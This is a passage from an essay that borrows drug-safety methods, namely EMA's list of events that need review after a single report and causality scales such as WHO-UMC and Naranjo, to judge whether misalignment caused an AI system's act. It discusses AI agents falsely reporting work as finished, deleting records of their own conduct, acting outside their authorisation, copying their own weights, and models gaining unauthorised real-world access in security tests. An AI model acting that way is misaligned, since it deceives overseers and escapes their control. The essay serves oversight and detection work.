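Statistics cannot show why M makes false claims. The 40 reports might reflect a tool that returned "success" when a job had failed, long sessions in which M lost track of what it had done, or training that rewarded M for appearing to finish its work. Only the training explanation might amount to misalignment, but all three would produce the same count in the table. Raising the threshold from 2 to 10 would make chance a less likely explanation but would not help investigators choose among these three. To do that, they need to read the transcripts and tool logs and, where possible, try to reproduce the behaviour under changed conditions.

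## Listing the events that need review after a single report

European regulators keep a short list of designated medical events, which an assessor reviews regardless of the statistics. The list had 62 entries when the European Medicines Agency published it (Mezher, 2016, *EMA Releases List of Medical Events for Pharmacovigilance Monitoring*). They include liver failure, blindness, inflammation of the pancreas, anaphylactic shock (an allergic reaction in which blood pressure collapses), pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic heart rhythm that stops the heart from pumping).

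The European Medicines Agency describes the events on its list as inherently serious and often medicine-related, and it leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, such as heart attacks. A single heart attack would not point to a drug, so regulators have to find that kind of harm by counting cases.

### How the short list differs from the long one

The same agency keeps a much longer list of important medical events, which had nearly 8,000 terms in 2016. EMA's *Inclusion/exclusion criteria for the “Important Medical Events” list* (2020) bases the list on the legal definition of a serious event. The list includes all cancers, dementia, pneumonia, depression and most disorders of heart rhythm. Many patients would have developed these conditions without any drug.

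The long list is partly based on cause, because it leaves out conditions that drugs don't produce. For example, it includes acquired haemophilia, which can begin in adulthood, but not inherited haemophilia. Still, a term needs only a possible connection with drugs to stay on the long list, whereas most terms on the short list have a strong one.

Reviewers also use the long list to filter pairs that have already crossed a statistical threshold, whereas the short list requires no threshold. Some academic studies apply the short list only after a statistical test. *A real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of eslicarbazepine acetate* checked its 86 statistical signals for an epilepsy drug and found three designated events. *Adverse drug reactions to atezolizumab in combination with bevacizumab in hepatocellular carcinoma* did the same for a liver cancer treatment and found ten. A designated event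 with one report could not have appeared in either study's results. One of the three events found for the epilepsy drug, a severe peeling of the skin, had only four reports. The short list is meant to catch such events, which Europe's usual minimum of five reports would exclude.

### Why one report can be enough

Suppose drugs cause 80% of all cases of a rare skin condition and 2% of all headaches. Before anyone reads the details of a report, the chance that a drug was responsible is 80% for the skin condition and 2% for a headache. These chances are called prior probabilities.

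The details then move the figure up or down. In odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how many times likelier the evidence is if a drug was the cause)

Suppose the patient fell ill a week after the first dose, and this timing is five times as likely if the drug caused the illness as if something else did.

| | Rare skin condition | Headache |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 2% |
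| Starting odds | 4 to 1 | 1 to 49 |
| Odds after the timing evidence | 20 to 1 | 5 to 49 |
| Probability after the timing evidence | 95% | 9% |

With the same clue, the drug almost certainly caused the skin condition but is still unlikely to have caused the headache. To raise the probability that the drug caused the headache to 80%, where the skin condition started, a reviewer would need evidence 196 times as likely if the drug caused the headache as if it didn't. A single headache report seldom contains evidence that strong.

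Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and comes away, is a real example of this kind of event and is on the short list. According to *Toxic epidermal necrolysis and Stevens-Johnson syndrome* (Harr and French, 2010), the syndrome and its more extensive form affect about one or two people per million each year. Drugs cause most cases, though infections can also cause it. If 20,000 people take a new drug for a year, one would expect only 0.02 to 0.04 cases among them from all causes.

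The 80% applies to drugs as a group, so if the patient was taking three medicines and nothing distinguishes them, each has a prior probability of about 27%. EMA accordingly says that the prior probability is high for one of the products named in the report.

### Why seriousness is a different matter

EMA's guideline states that the seriousness of an event "does not obviously relate" to the probability that the drug caused it. Cancer patients often die of cancer, for example, so a death during treatment is very weak evidence that the treatment was responsible. EMA still gives serious events priority because the consequences are worse if the drug is the cause. Seriousness determines the order in which assessors read reports, but a high prior probability that the drug caused the event is what justifies suspecting it after a single report.

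The precision figures that Candore gives for EudraVigilance show the difference.

| Reason for highlighting the pair | All such pairs | Pairs with no statistical flag (minimum of three reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Designated medical event | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Important medical event with a fatal outcome | 5.4% | 2.3% |

Designated events remained almost as informative when there was no statistical signal, but deaths became much less informative. EMA calls flagging every death a rather imprecise criterion that may produce many false positives.

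The 15.4% is far below the invented 80%, for several likely reasons. A report that names three suspected drugs produces three pairs, of which perhaps one is right. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also lists some events because missing them would be so harmful, even where drugs cause a smaller share of cases. And reactions that nobody has recognised yet count as false alarms, as they do with the statistical flags. A designated event leads only to a careful reading, and most careful readings end without a finding. In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals of all kinds, closed 894 without validating them and sent 33 to its risk committee.

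Listing an event doesn't guarantee a fast review either. By the time someone announced a signal about a listed event, the World Health Organization's database typically held about 15 reports of it, compared with about 20 for other events, but the time since the first report was no shorter. Some of those reports may never have reached the people who made the announcement. Still, a developer that copies the list should set a review deadline and name a reader for every entry.

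### Sorting AI acts by gravity and by cause

An AI developer could sort acts in the same way, by how grave they are and by how rarely ordinary faults produce them. The second measure needs some care. Inherited haemophilia is rare, but its rarity is no evidence against a drug. Likewise, an act that ordinary faults seldom produce is suspicious only if misaligned aims produce it more often. The quantity that matters is the share

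m / (m + f)

where m is the number of times misaligned aims lead to the act and f is the number of times ordinary faults do.

Suppose that in ten million agent sessions, faults cause 1,000 unrequested file deletions and misaligned aims cause 5. Before any investigation, the probability that misaligned aims caused a single reported deletion is 5 in 1,005, or 0.5%. Suppose also that the deleted file was the record of the agent's own failed work in 4 of the 5 misaligned deletions but only 2 of the 1,000 faulty ones. For a report of that kind, the probability is 4 in 6, or 67%. But agents that clean up after themselves may well delete the folders that hold logs. If 50 of the faulty deletions destroy such a record, the probability falls to 4 in 54, or 7%. Whether this kind of deletion belongs on the single-report list therefore depends on how often faults cause it, which has to be measured.

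The placements below rest on argument alone, and measurements could move any of them.

| Act, as a coder would record it | Gravity | Ordinary faults that produce it | Evidence that would place it | Provisional treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an overseer an account that contradicts a logged action | High, because it disables the check on other acts | Lost context; a tool that wrongly returned "success" | How often this happens while the action is still in the model's context | Review one report if the action was in context |
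| Altered or deleted the record of its own conduct | High | Clean-up routines; wrong folder | How often scripts and agents with planted faults destroy such records | Review one report |
| Acted on a system outside its authorisation | High | Loose permissions; vague instructions | Whether a stated limit or technical barrier existed, and how the agent got past it | Review one report if it got round a barrier |
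| Copied its own weights to another machine | Very high | A backup or migration that staff had ordered | A register of authorised copies | Review one report |
| Deleted a user's files | Depends on backups | Mistyped path; overbroad command | Investigation of a random sample of deletions | Repair at once, then count |
| Reported unfinished work as finished | Usually low | Tool errors; losing track in a long session | Checks of claims in random sessions | Count |

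The wording of an entry can decide its place on the list. For the act at the top of the table, the coders' rule against adding a diagnosis excludes "hid an action from its overseer", but the neutral wording covers many more innocent cases, including a model that lost the earlier part of the conversation. Requiring that the action was still in the model's context removes many of these cases without asking anyone to guess at motives. Wording matters for the third entry too. Agents left their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, and an agent that did so when nothing blocked it is weaker evidence of misalignment than one that got around a barrier.

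Deleting users' files shows why the two measures have to stay separate. Losing a company's only copy of its accounts is a disaster, and the developer should respond within hours. But a mistyped path can cause this, so the report alone should not be enough to open a misalignment case.

A harmless act can also be strong evidence of its cause. Drug regulators can ignore such events. If an antibiotic turns a patient's urine orange, the cause is obvious and nobody needs to assess it. A model that falsifies a worthless log in a practice environment has also harmed nobody, but the same tendency could matter a great deal in a model that controls something valuable. A developer worried about misalignment should therefore list some harmless acts, although the European list includes only serious events.

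### Measuring the share

Doctors learned what share of skin reactions drugs cause by investigating individual cases over decades, and they could also study patients who took no drugs. AI developers have no group of models known to be free of misaligned aims, so they can't directly count how often such models alter their logs.

Developers could also estimate f from ordinary scripts. Scripts have no aims, so the rate at which they destroy records gives a rough idea of how often software does so by accident. They could also plant faults in test sessions, such as a tool that returns the wrong folder, and count how often the agent then commits each act. To show that an act occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 such sessions, they would need about 300,000 sessions without a case, by the rule of three.

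Estimating m is harder. A developer could train a model to conceal its mistakes and record which acts it then commits. This would show how characteristic each act is of concealment, which is the multiplier in the odds formula. The developer still would not know how many models in ordinary use aim to conceal their mistakes, and that number is one of the two quantities needed for any starting probability. For now, a developer can defend the order of acts on its list better than a percentage for any of them.

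### Escalating by severity

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, also want a single incident to be enough for review in some cases, but they pick the cases by severity. They study harm to users of different ages and weight each incident by five features of the user's situation. Two of these are how well the user can judge what the system is and how far to trust it, and how much the user can commit based on its answers. An incident in which a poor judge of the system has a lot at stake would go to the deploying company, regulators and national cybersecurity bodies, while low-weight incidents would not, even in large numbers.

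If a man with early dementia moved his pension because a chatbot misread a tax rule, his case alone would trigger escalation under this proposal. It should, since the harm is large and others like him may be using the same product. But the most likely cause is an ordinary error. If the same rule triggered a misalignment commitment, it would, like EMA's flag for deaths, bring in many cases that misalignment didn't cause. Williams and Scurrell don't propose that use, and they present their framework as a complement to alignment research. They call the five features hypotheses that need testing, and they set no weights or cut-offs.

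They do not dismiss counting either, since they recommend that regulators pool low-severity signals to catch harms that build up slowly.

They argue that when a company deploys an agent, the power to commit someone to a consequence passes from the user to the system. An unrequested deletion that is a nuisance in a test folder would be a catastrophe in a hospital's patient records. A developer should therefore regrade each act in the gravity column whenever it gives an agent wider permissions, without waiting for a report.

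### Acts that nobody thought to list

A list written in advance can include only events that people thought of. A new model might evade supervision in a way the list doesn't describe, and a reviewer using the list might dismiss the report because it matches no entry.

EMA calls its list a safety net and states that it isn't a comprehensive set of terms for signal detection. Regulators also use statistical screening and read cases, so they can still detect an unlisted event, though more slowly. EMA tells regulators to review the list periodically based on experience and its performance. Revisions had not lengthened the list by early 2023, when it still had 62 terms.

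Yearly review suits medicine, because the ways a human body can fail change little from year to year. AI developers add tools and release new versions within months, so a list reviewed yearly would be out of date much of the time. It would be better to review the list at each release. Between releases, any reviewer should be able to open a case on an unlisted act by writing down why no ordinary fault seems to explain it.

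The developer should also use experience to remove entries from the list. If investigators review 30 reports of an act and trace every one to an ordinary fault, the share due to misaligned aims could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. For copying weights, that possibility is ample reason to keep reviewing every report. For a minor act, the developer might start counting reports instead of reviewing each one. The developer should set these cut-offs before the reviews begin, because it is easiest to decide that an entry is unnecessary just after it has delayed a release.

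EMA published its list to make its approach transparent, and an AI developer has the same reason to publish one. But future models may learn from a published list which acts draw immediate review. If the developer published the entries but kept its detection methods private, outsiders could check whether it followed its own list, with less risk of teaching models how to avoid review.

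## Judging whether a drug caused one patient's reaction

An assessor who receives a report because of a statistical flag or a listed event has to judge case causality, meaning how likely it is that the drug harmed the patient. Proof is rare because few reactions are specific to one drug, diagnostic tests are usually missing, and giving the drug again to see what happens is seldom ethical, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*. Most cases therefore fall somewhere between certain and unlikely.

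Assessors mostly use one of two methods. The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and its Uppsala centre, gives criteria for choosing a category. The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, scores the answers to ten questions. Both rely on much the same evidence: the timing, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again.

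### Stopping the drug and giving it again

A dechallenge is positive if the event improves after the patient stops the drug. This is stronger evidence that the drug was the cause if the event was unlikely to improve anyway. If a rash has lasted three months and clears within days of stopping, the drug is a strong suspect, but many rashes clear within a week on their own. Doctors often prescribe a treatment at the same time, which may explain the improvement. Some harms, such as a stroke or a birth defect, do not reverse, so stopping the drug can't show whether it caused them. Some drugs stay in the body for weeks, so a reaction may continue long after the last dose.

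A positive rechallenge, in which the event returns when the patient takes the drug again, is stronger evidence because a coincidence would have to happen twice. Doctors rarely give the drug again on purpose, since a second reaction can be worse, and many rechallenges are accidental. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found evidence of a positive rechallenge in 6,228 of 1,484,350 US reports from 2024, or 0.4%.

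A negative rechallenge does not rule out the drug as a cause of the original reaction. Many people who take amoxicillin during glandular fever develop a rash, yet most of them can take it safely later. The infection and the drug seem to produce the rash together, and only the drug is present the second time.

### The WHO-UMC categories

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Response to withdrawal | Rechallenge | Specific event or recognised mechanism |
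|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible | Satisfactory, if necessary | Required |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable | Disease and other drugs are unlikely causes | Clinically reasonable | Not required | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | May be missing or unclear | Not required | Not required |
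| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable, but not impossible | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion |
| Conditional or unclassified | More data needed or under examination | As for timing | As for timing | As for timing | As for timing |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Information insufficient or contradictory, with no way to add to it or verify it | As for timing | As for timing | As for timing | As for timing |

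An assessor starts with "possible" or "probable", whichever fits their first impression of the case, because these are by far the most common categories. They then check the report against that category's criteria. If the evidence is stronger than the criteria require, they try the next category up, and if it is weaker, the next one down, until the criteria fit.

Small differences in wording separate the categories. Timing is "reasonable" if it is not unreasonable, but "plausible" only if it positively supports the drug as the cause. A move from "possible" to "probable" requires some information about what happened after the patient stopped the drug, and no other explanation that is equally likely. A move from "probable" to "certain" also requires the event to be a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, such as anaphylaxis immediately after a drug that the patient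 has taken before. Any other event cannot be rated "certain", even if it returns on rechallenge.

The guidance is inconsistent about the "unlikely" category. Its table requires both improbable timing and another plausible explanation, but under its commentary either a poor time relationship or a more likely explanation may be enough. If the timing fits the drug but a second drug is a more likely cause, an assessor following the table could choose "possible", while one following the commentary could choose "unlikely".

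### The Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale replaces this stepwise judgment with a points total. Each answer scores between −1 and +2, and "don't know" scores 0. The total ranges from −4 to 13, where 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

The last three columns of the table give scores for three versions of an invented case. A patient starts an antibiotic and develops a rash, which a doctor examines and photographs. Rashes are a known reaction to this antibiotic, and the rash clears when the patient stops taking it. In version A, the patient starts the antibiotic on the same day as a second drug that can also cause rashes. In version B, there is no second drug and the doctor finds no other likely cause. Version C is the same as B, except that the patient later takes the antibiotic again and the rash returns.

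| Question | Yes | No | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
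| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did its severity rise or fall with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
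| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **4** | **7** | **9** |

The two methods agree that A is "possible" and B is "probable". C scores "definite" on the Naranjo scale, but its WHO-UMC category depends on the type of rash. An ordinary blotchy rash has many causes, so C would remain "probable". A fixed drug eruption, a patch that flares in the same place each time the patient takes the drug, is specific enough that C could be "certain".

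Question 5 can move the total by three points, the same as questions 2 and 4 and more than any other question. It can also produce a higher score when the assessor knows less. If nobody asked what else the patient was taking, the answer is "don't know" and the total is 5, which is "probable". Finding out about the second drug lowers it to 4. Under the WHO-UMC system, an assessor who cannot say whether another cause is likely would have trouble justifying anything above "possible".

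Almost every report with dates earns two points on Question 2, because the event nearly always followed the drug. The score is the same whether the rash began after an hour or after six months. Question 1 gives a lower score to reactions that nobody has reported before, although these are what regulators are looking for. If nobody had ever reported a rash with this antibiotic, version C would score 8 and drop to "probable". The WHO-UMC system gives previous knowledge a smaller role for this reason. Question 10 is about whether the event happened, which has little to do with what caused it, but it earns as many points as a positive dechallenge.

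Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, note that nobody has justified the scale's points or cut-offs, in the original publication or since. The scale also assesses one drug at a time and ignores drug interactions, as *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes. With the WHO-UMC system, an assessor can handle an interaction by judging the drug that altered the other's effect.

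### The Liverpool tool, RUCAM and Bayesian calculation

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 2008 systematic review by Agbabiaka, Savović and Ernst found 34 methods for assessing causality and sorted them into three families. The first is expert judgment, also called global introspection, which includes the WHO-UMC system. The second is algorithms, such as the Naranjo scale. The third is Bayesian methods, which calculate the probability that the drug caused the reaction.

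Gallagher and colleagues designed the Liverpool tool after having trouble using the Naranjo scale in a study of children admitted to hospital. Some children had repeated episodes of fever and low white blood cell counts during chemotherapy. The investigators unanimously considered these reactions definite, but the Naranjo scores fell short of the 9 points needed for that rating. They replaced the points with a flowchart, dropped the placebo question, and gave an earlier identical reaction to the same drug as much weight as a positive rechallenge. In testing, 85% of the judgments made with their first version were "definite", which they considered too many, so they revised it twice.

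In the flowchart, an assessor's earlier answers determine which questions come up. An assessor who is unsure whether the patient's illness caused the event is never asked about rechallenge, so the best evidence in the file may go unused.

Some algorithms cover only one organ. The best known is RUCAM, the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method, which covers liver injury. The assessor first classifies the injury using the levels of two enzymes, ALT and alkaline phosphatase, each divided by the upper limit of its normal range. The assessor then scores the timing, the fall in enzyme levels after the patient stops the drug, risk factors such as alcohol, other drugs, other causes such as viral hepatitis, the drug's record of liver injury, and any rechallenge. For one type of injury, the fall in enzyme levels earns three points if ALT drops at least halfway from its peak to the upper limit of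 normal within 8 days, and two if this takes up to 30 days. By contrast, Naranjo's question 3 gives one point for any improvement after the patient stops the drug.

This precision requires data that many reports lack. *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* used the Naranjo scale for published cases because many of them omitted the normal limits or repeat enzyme tests that RUCAM needs, while acknowledging that Naranjo performs worse on liver injury. Naranjo's sensitivity is 54% and its negative predictive value is 29%, so about seven in ten of the cases it rejects are real drug injuries. The negative predictive value would be higher in a group with a smaller share of real drug injuries.

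A Bayesian calculation uses the same reasoning as the odds formula for designated medical events, but covers several possible causes at once. For the invented rash, suppose that among 1,000 similar patients the antibiotic and the second drug would each cause a rash in 50, and everything else in 10. Suppose also that the timing is 1.5 times as likely if either drug caused the rash as if something else did. Finally, suppose the chance that the rash clears within a week is 90% if the patient has stopped the drug responsible, 10% if the patient is still taking it, and 75% if neither drug was responsible.

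If the patient stopped both drugs, the weights are

Antibiotic: 50 × 1.5 × 0.90 = 67.5

Second drug: 50 × 1.5 × 0.90 = 67.5

Other causes: 10 × 0.75 = 7.5

The probability that the antibiotic caused the rash is 67.5/142.5, or 47%. If the patient stopped only the antibiotic, the second drug's weight falls to 7.5 and the antibiotic's probability rises to 82%. For version C, suppose that the rash returns in 90% of patients if the antibiotic caused it and in 5% if it did not.

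| What happened | Naranjo | WHO-UMC | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second drug, patient stopped both (version A) | 4, possible | Possible | 47% |
| Second drug, patient stopped only the antibiotic | 4, possible | Probable, if the assessor now thinks the second drug unlikely | 82% |
| No second drug (version B) | 7, probable | Probable | 90% |
| No second drug, positive rechallenge (version C) | 9, definite | Probable, or certain for a specific reaction | 99% |

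Two cases with the same Naranjo total of 4 have probabilities of 47% and 82%, because question 3 does not ask which drugs the patient stopped. An assessor could raise the second row's total to 7 by deciding that the second drug could no longer have caused the rash, but the wording of question 5 does not make that interpretation obvious.

The calculated probability depends on how often the drug causes the reaction. If the antibiotic caused rashes in only 10 of 1,000 patients instead of 50, the probability in version B would be 64% instead of 90%. For new drugs, which regulators most need to assess, nobody knows that rate yet. *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* (2016) says that Bayesian methods are more credible but less accepted because their calculations are complex. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to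 consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, add that algorithms and probabilistic methods have both been hard to apply reliably, so assessors use expert judgment most.

None of the 34 methods has become the accepted standard, mainly because there is seldom independent proof of what caused a reaction. Without that proof, nobody can show that one method is more accurate than another, so researchers usually measure whether different assessors reach the same answer.

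### How often assessors agree

These studies use kappa, mostly in a simpler form that counts every disagreement equally, unlike the form used to test the scoring of social media posts. In the study by Mouton and colleagues, two assessors using the WHO-UMC system chose the same category in 34 of 48 cases, or 71%. Given how often they used each category, they would have agreed in about 26% of cases by chance, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or 0.61.

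| Study | Assessors and cases | WHO-UMC | Naranjo | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues, 1981 | The scale's developers; published case reports | Not tested | 0.69 to 0.86 | Not tested |
| Gallagher and colleagues, original cases | 7 developers of the Liverpool tool; 40 hospital cases | Not tested | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, new cases | The same 7; 40 further cases | Not tested | 0.44 | 0.60 |
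| Mouton and colleagues | 4 experienced assessors; 48 hospital cases in South Africa | 0.61 | Not tested | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 1 pharmacist and 3 pharmacy students; 44 hospital cases in Brazil | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Ha and colleagues | 3 experts; 337 drug-event pairs from 55 US reports | 0.76 | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies use different versions of kappa and different mixes of cases. The 1981 range, which Mouton and colleagues quote, covers separate pairs of assessors. Even so, both tools did best when used by the people who designed them. Naranjo and colleagues found that pairs of assessors agreed much less without the scale (0.21 to 0.37), but two later comparisons found that the scale did no better than expert judgment.

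For each case, Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned two of their four assessors to use the WHO-UMC system and the other two to use the Liverpool tool. This is better than testing the methods one after the other because nobody saw the same case twice. But the assessors were used to expert judgment and new to the flowchart, which probably explains some of the gap between the methods. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), four judges applied ten algorithms to every case, and none of the ten had an agreement score above 0.36. With only 44 cases, the margins of error were wide (0.10 to 0.53 for WHO-UMC and 0.08 to 0.39 for Naranjo), so the study is weak evidence for ranking the methods. It is stronger evidence that agreement is low across all ten, although three of the four judges were students.

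Much of the disagreement is over whether something else could have caused the event. In the South African study, the two clinicians thought the patient's illness was an unlikely cause in 17 of 27 answers, and the two pharmacists thought so in 7 of 28. Naranjo and colleagues had also found that pharmacists and physicians answered the question about other causes differently. The clinicians' answers could be more accurate, because a doctor who often sees the illness may have a better sense of what it can do, or they could reflect a habit of the profession.

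Training helps experts agree. Ha and colleagues' three experts missed their agreement target in a first pilot, discussed how to interpret the criteria, and then reached 0.64 in a second pilot and 0.76 in the main study. But their cases were easier than average, since each had full start and end dates for every drug, and 61% of the pairs were "unlikely". *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), by FDA staff and academic colleagues, reports a less favourable result. Three adjudicators classified reports on a five-point scale, and all three agreed on only 61% of reports, even after the researchers merged the categories into two groups, "possible" or stronger and the rest.

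However, critics cited by Mouton and colleagues argue that pushing for high agreement suppresses useful disagreement. If one competent person rates a case "probable" and another rates it "unlikely", a reviewer learns that the evidence supports both readings. An agency should therefore keep both ratings and the reasons for them alongside the agreed result.

### Automated assessment

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, so researchers have been testing whether language models can score them.

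Ha and colleagues tested four models, from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 families, with six styles of prompt. Agreement with the experts' majority view (kappa) ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. The best overall configuration correctly identified 91% of the "unlikely" pairs but only 28% of the "possible" ones, and "possible" is one of the two most common categories in ordinary reports. A model that handles only the easy cases could still save time if people read the rest.

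Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had GPT-5.2 answer the Naranjo questions for 723 US reports. It chose the same category as the experts 45% of the time, and its total scores had a correlation of just 0.08 with theirs. Agreement rose to 72% when the researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, for each case to match the experts' answers as closely as possible. This method can't be used on a new report unless an expert scores it first. They found no single temperature that worked better in general, and picking the best of several random attempts would raise agreement even if the temperature had no effect.

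An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), tested three small medical models on 150 reports. The best combination of model and prompt agreed with the experts 64% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other on every question in every report. Given the kappas above, this suggests that the reports left little room for judgment or that the experts did not work separately.

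*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports the highest agreement on the Naranjo scale. Four AI agents gathered evidence on 1,562 drug-event pairs by searching the literature, checking the drug's label and summarising the case. The final categories matched the expert reference for 79.4% of pairs (κ = 0.59). But a junior assessor turned the agents' notes into scores, and a junior assessor, apparently the same one, had also made the initial scores behind the reference, so some of the agreement may be one person agreeing with their own earlier view. One report also supplied 371 of the pairs. Kappa was only 0.27 on question 5, where human assessors also disagree.

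The same study was also limited by missing information, which a better model would not fix. For every pair, questions 4 and 6 to 9 scored zero because the reports contained nothing about rechallenge, placebo, blood levels, changes of dose or earlier reactions. Such a report can score at most 7, so none could be rated "definite". The experts rated 867 pairs "doubtful", 685 "possible" and 10 "probable". In the GPT-5.2 study, the experts gave no points for timing in 99% of reports because the treatment dates were missing, while the model often assumed that the drug had come first. That assumption may usually be right, but it makes the score depend on a guess.

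FDA reviewers were willing to use software that finds duplicate reports, but not software that assesses whether a drug caused a reaction. Ball and colleagues explain that reviewers can quickly check a suspected duplicate, but have nothing to check the software's causal assessments against because nobody has fully written down how experts infer a cause from a case.

### What the scales can be used for

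According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, standard methods reduce disagreement, classify how likely a link is, mark individual reports and improve scientific evaluation. Their most immediate use is sorting reports. A reviewer with 40 reports of liver failure can start with the few rated "certain" or "probable", look for missing information on the "conditional" ones, and avoid counting the "unassessable" ones as evidence for or against the drug. To assess the reports as a group, reviewers use other tools, such as the Bradford Hill considerations described on the Centre's *Clinical assessment* page.

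The scales also record the reasons for a judgment. A second assessor can only agree or disagree with a bare "probable", but can challenge a recorded "no" to question 5 by pointing to the other drug on the patient's chart. Hammad and colleagues recommend judging what condition the patient had separately from what caused it, two questions that assessors often mix. For example, two blood disorders can both begin with a low platelet count, and an assessor who picks the wrong one will look for the wrong causes.

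The methods cannot give a measured probability. Naranjo and colleagues called theirs a probability scale, but a total of 7 does not mean that the drug was responsible in 70% of such cases, or in any other known share. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says that no system has been shown to estimate the likelihood precisely and reliably, and that causality assessment cannot prove a link.

A category is therefore a poor basis for an automatic rule unless the rule specifies who assigns it. In the South African study, one assessor tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method they used. A rule that required action after three "probable" cases could give different results depending on who assessed them. A rule based on an equivalent scale for AI systems would also need to specify who assigns the category.

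## Judging whether misalignment caused one AI system's act

A drug assessor usually knows that the patient took the drug. With misalignment, the suspected cause is an aim, and nothing in the record establishes that the AI system had it. An assessor has to infer both that the aim existed and that it led to the act, often from a single transcript. A doctor would face the same problem if a patient had a rash and nobody knew whether the patient had taken the suspected antibiotic.

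This makes it easy to argue in a circle. Someone who believes that the coding agent deleted its log to hide a failed repair may cite the deletion as proof that it wanted to hide the failure. To avoid this, an assessor needs evidence of the agent's aim besides the act, such as what the agent wrote beforehand, what it does in similar sessions, or whether it still deletes the log when the log records no failure.

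### Other causes of the same act

Drug assessors look for an illness or a second drug that could explain the event. Someone assessing an AI system's act has at least five alternative causes to check.

| Rival cause | How it could explain the missing log | What an assessor could change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The user asked for a tidy folder | Say that logs must stay |
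| Faulty test or software setup | A tool listed the log among the temporary files | Correct the tool's output |
| Role-play | The system prompt cast the agent as a saboteur | Remove the role |
| Malicious user or planted text | A web page that the agent read contained an order to delete logs | Remove the page |
| Plain error | The agent mistook the log for a temporary file | Give the log an unmistakable name |

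Finding another cause for an act does not rule out misalignment as a contributing cause. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Anthropic first concluded that the misconfiguration had also misled the model into thinking that nothing it touched was real. By September, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, it had instead concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and had classified the behaviour as misalignment.

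A separate incident had already weakened the first diagnosis. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain those actions.

As with the amoxicillin rash, an act may occur only when two causes are present. For each rival cause, an assessor should therefore ask whether it would have led a model with no misaligned aim to do the same thing. If an operator's script includes an instruction to delete every file, such a model would delete them too. If a test environment is left connected to real systems, a well-behaved model might notice that they are real and stop.

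The September diagnosis also raises a problem of definition. Anthropic named two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, and defined recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve the assigned task even when that could cause harm. Neither requires a secret goal. The model pursued the task its testers had set, but by means they would have forbidden. That counts as pursuing an unintended aim only if "aim" includes the limits on how the task may be done, so a developer's commitment needs to define the term in advance.

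The assessor should write down the suspected aim in a sentence before rating anything, for example "to make a failed repair look successful", because the same evidence may support one aim and count against another.

### Translating the drug criteria

Timing can be checked by finding when the agent got the information that would give it a reason to act, even though an aim itself has no start date. If the agent deleted the log before it ran the test that exposed its failed repair, it can't have been hiding the failure. If it deleted the log straight after seeing the test result, the timing fits concealment, but it also fits a routine clean-up at the end of a job. Timed records of the agent's commands are therefore as useful here as treatment dates are in judging whether a drug caused a reaction.

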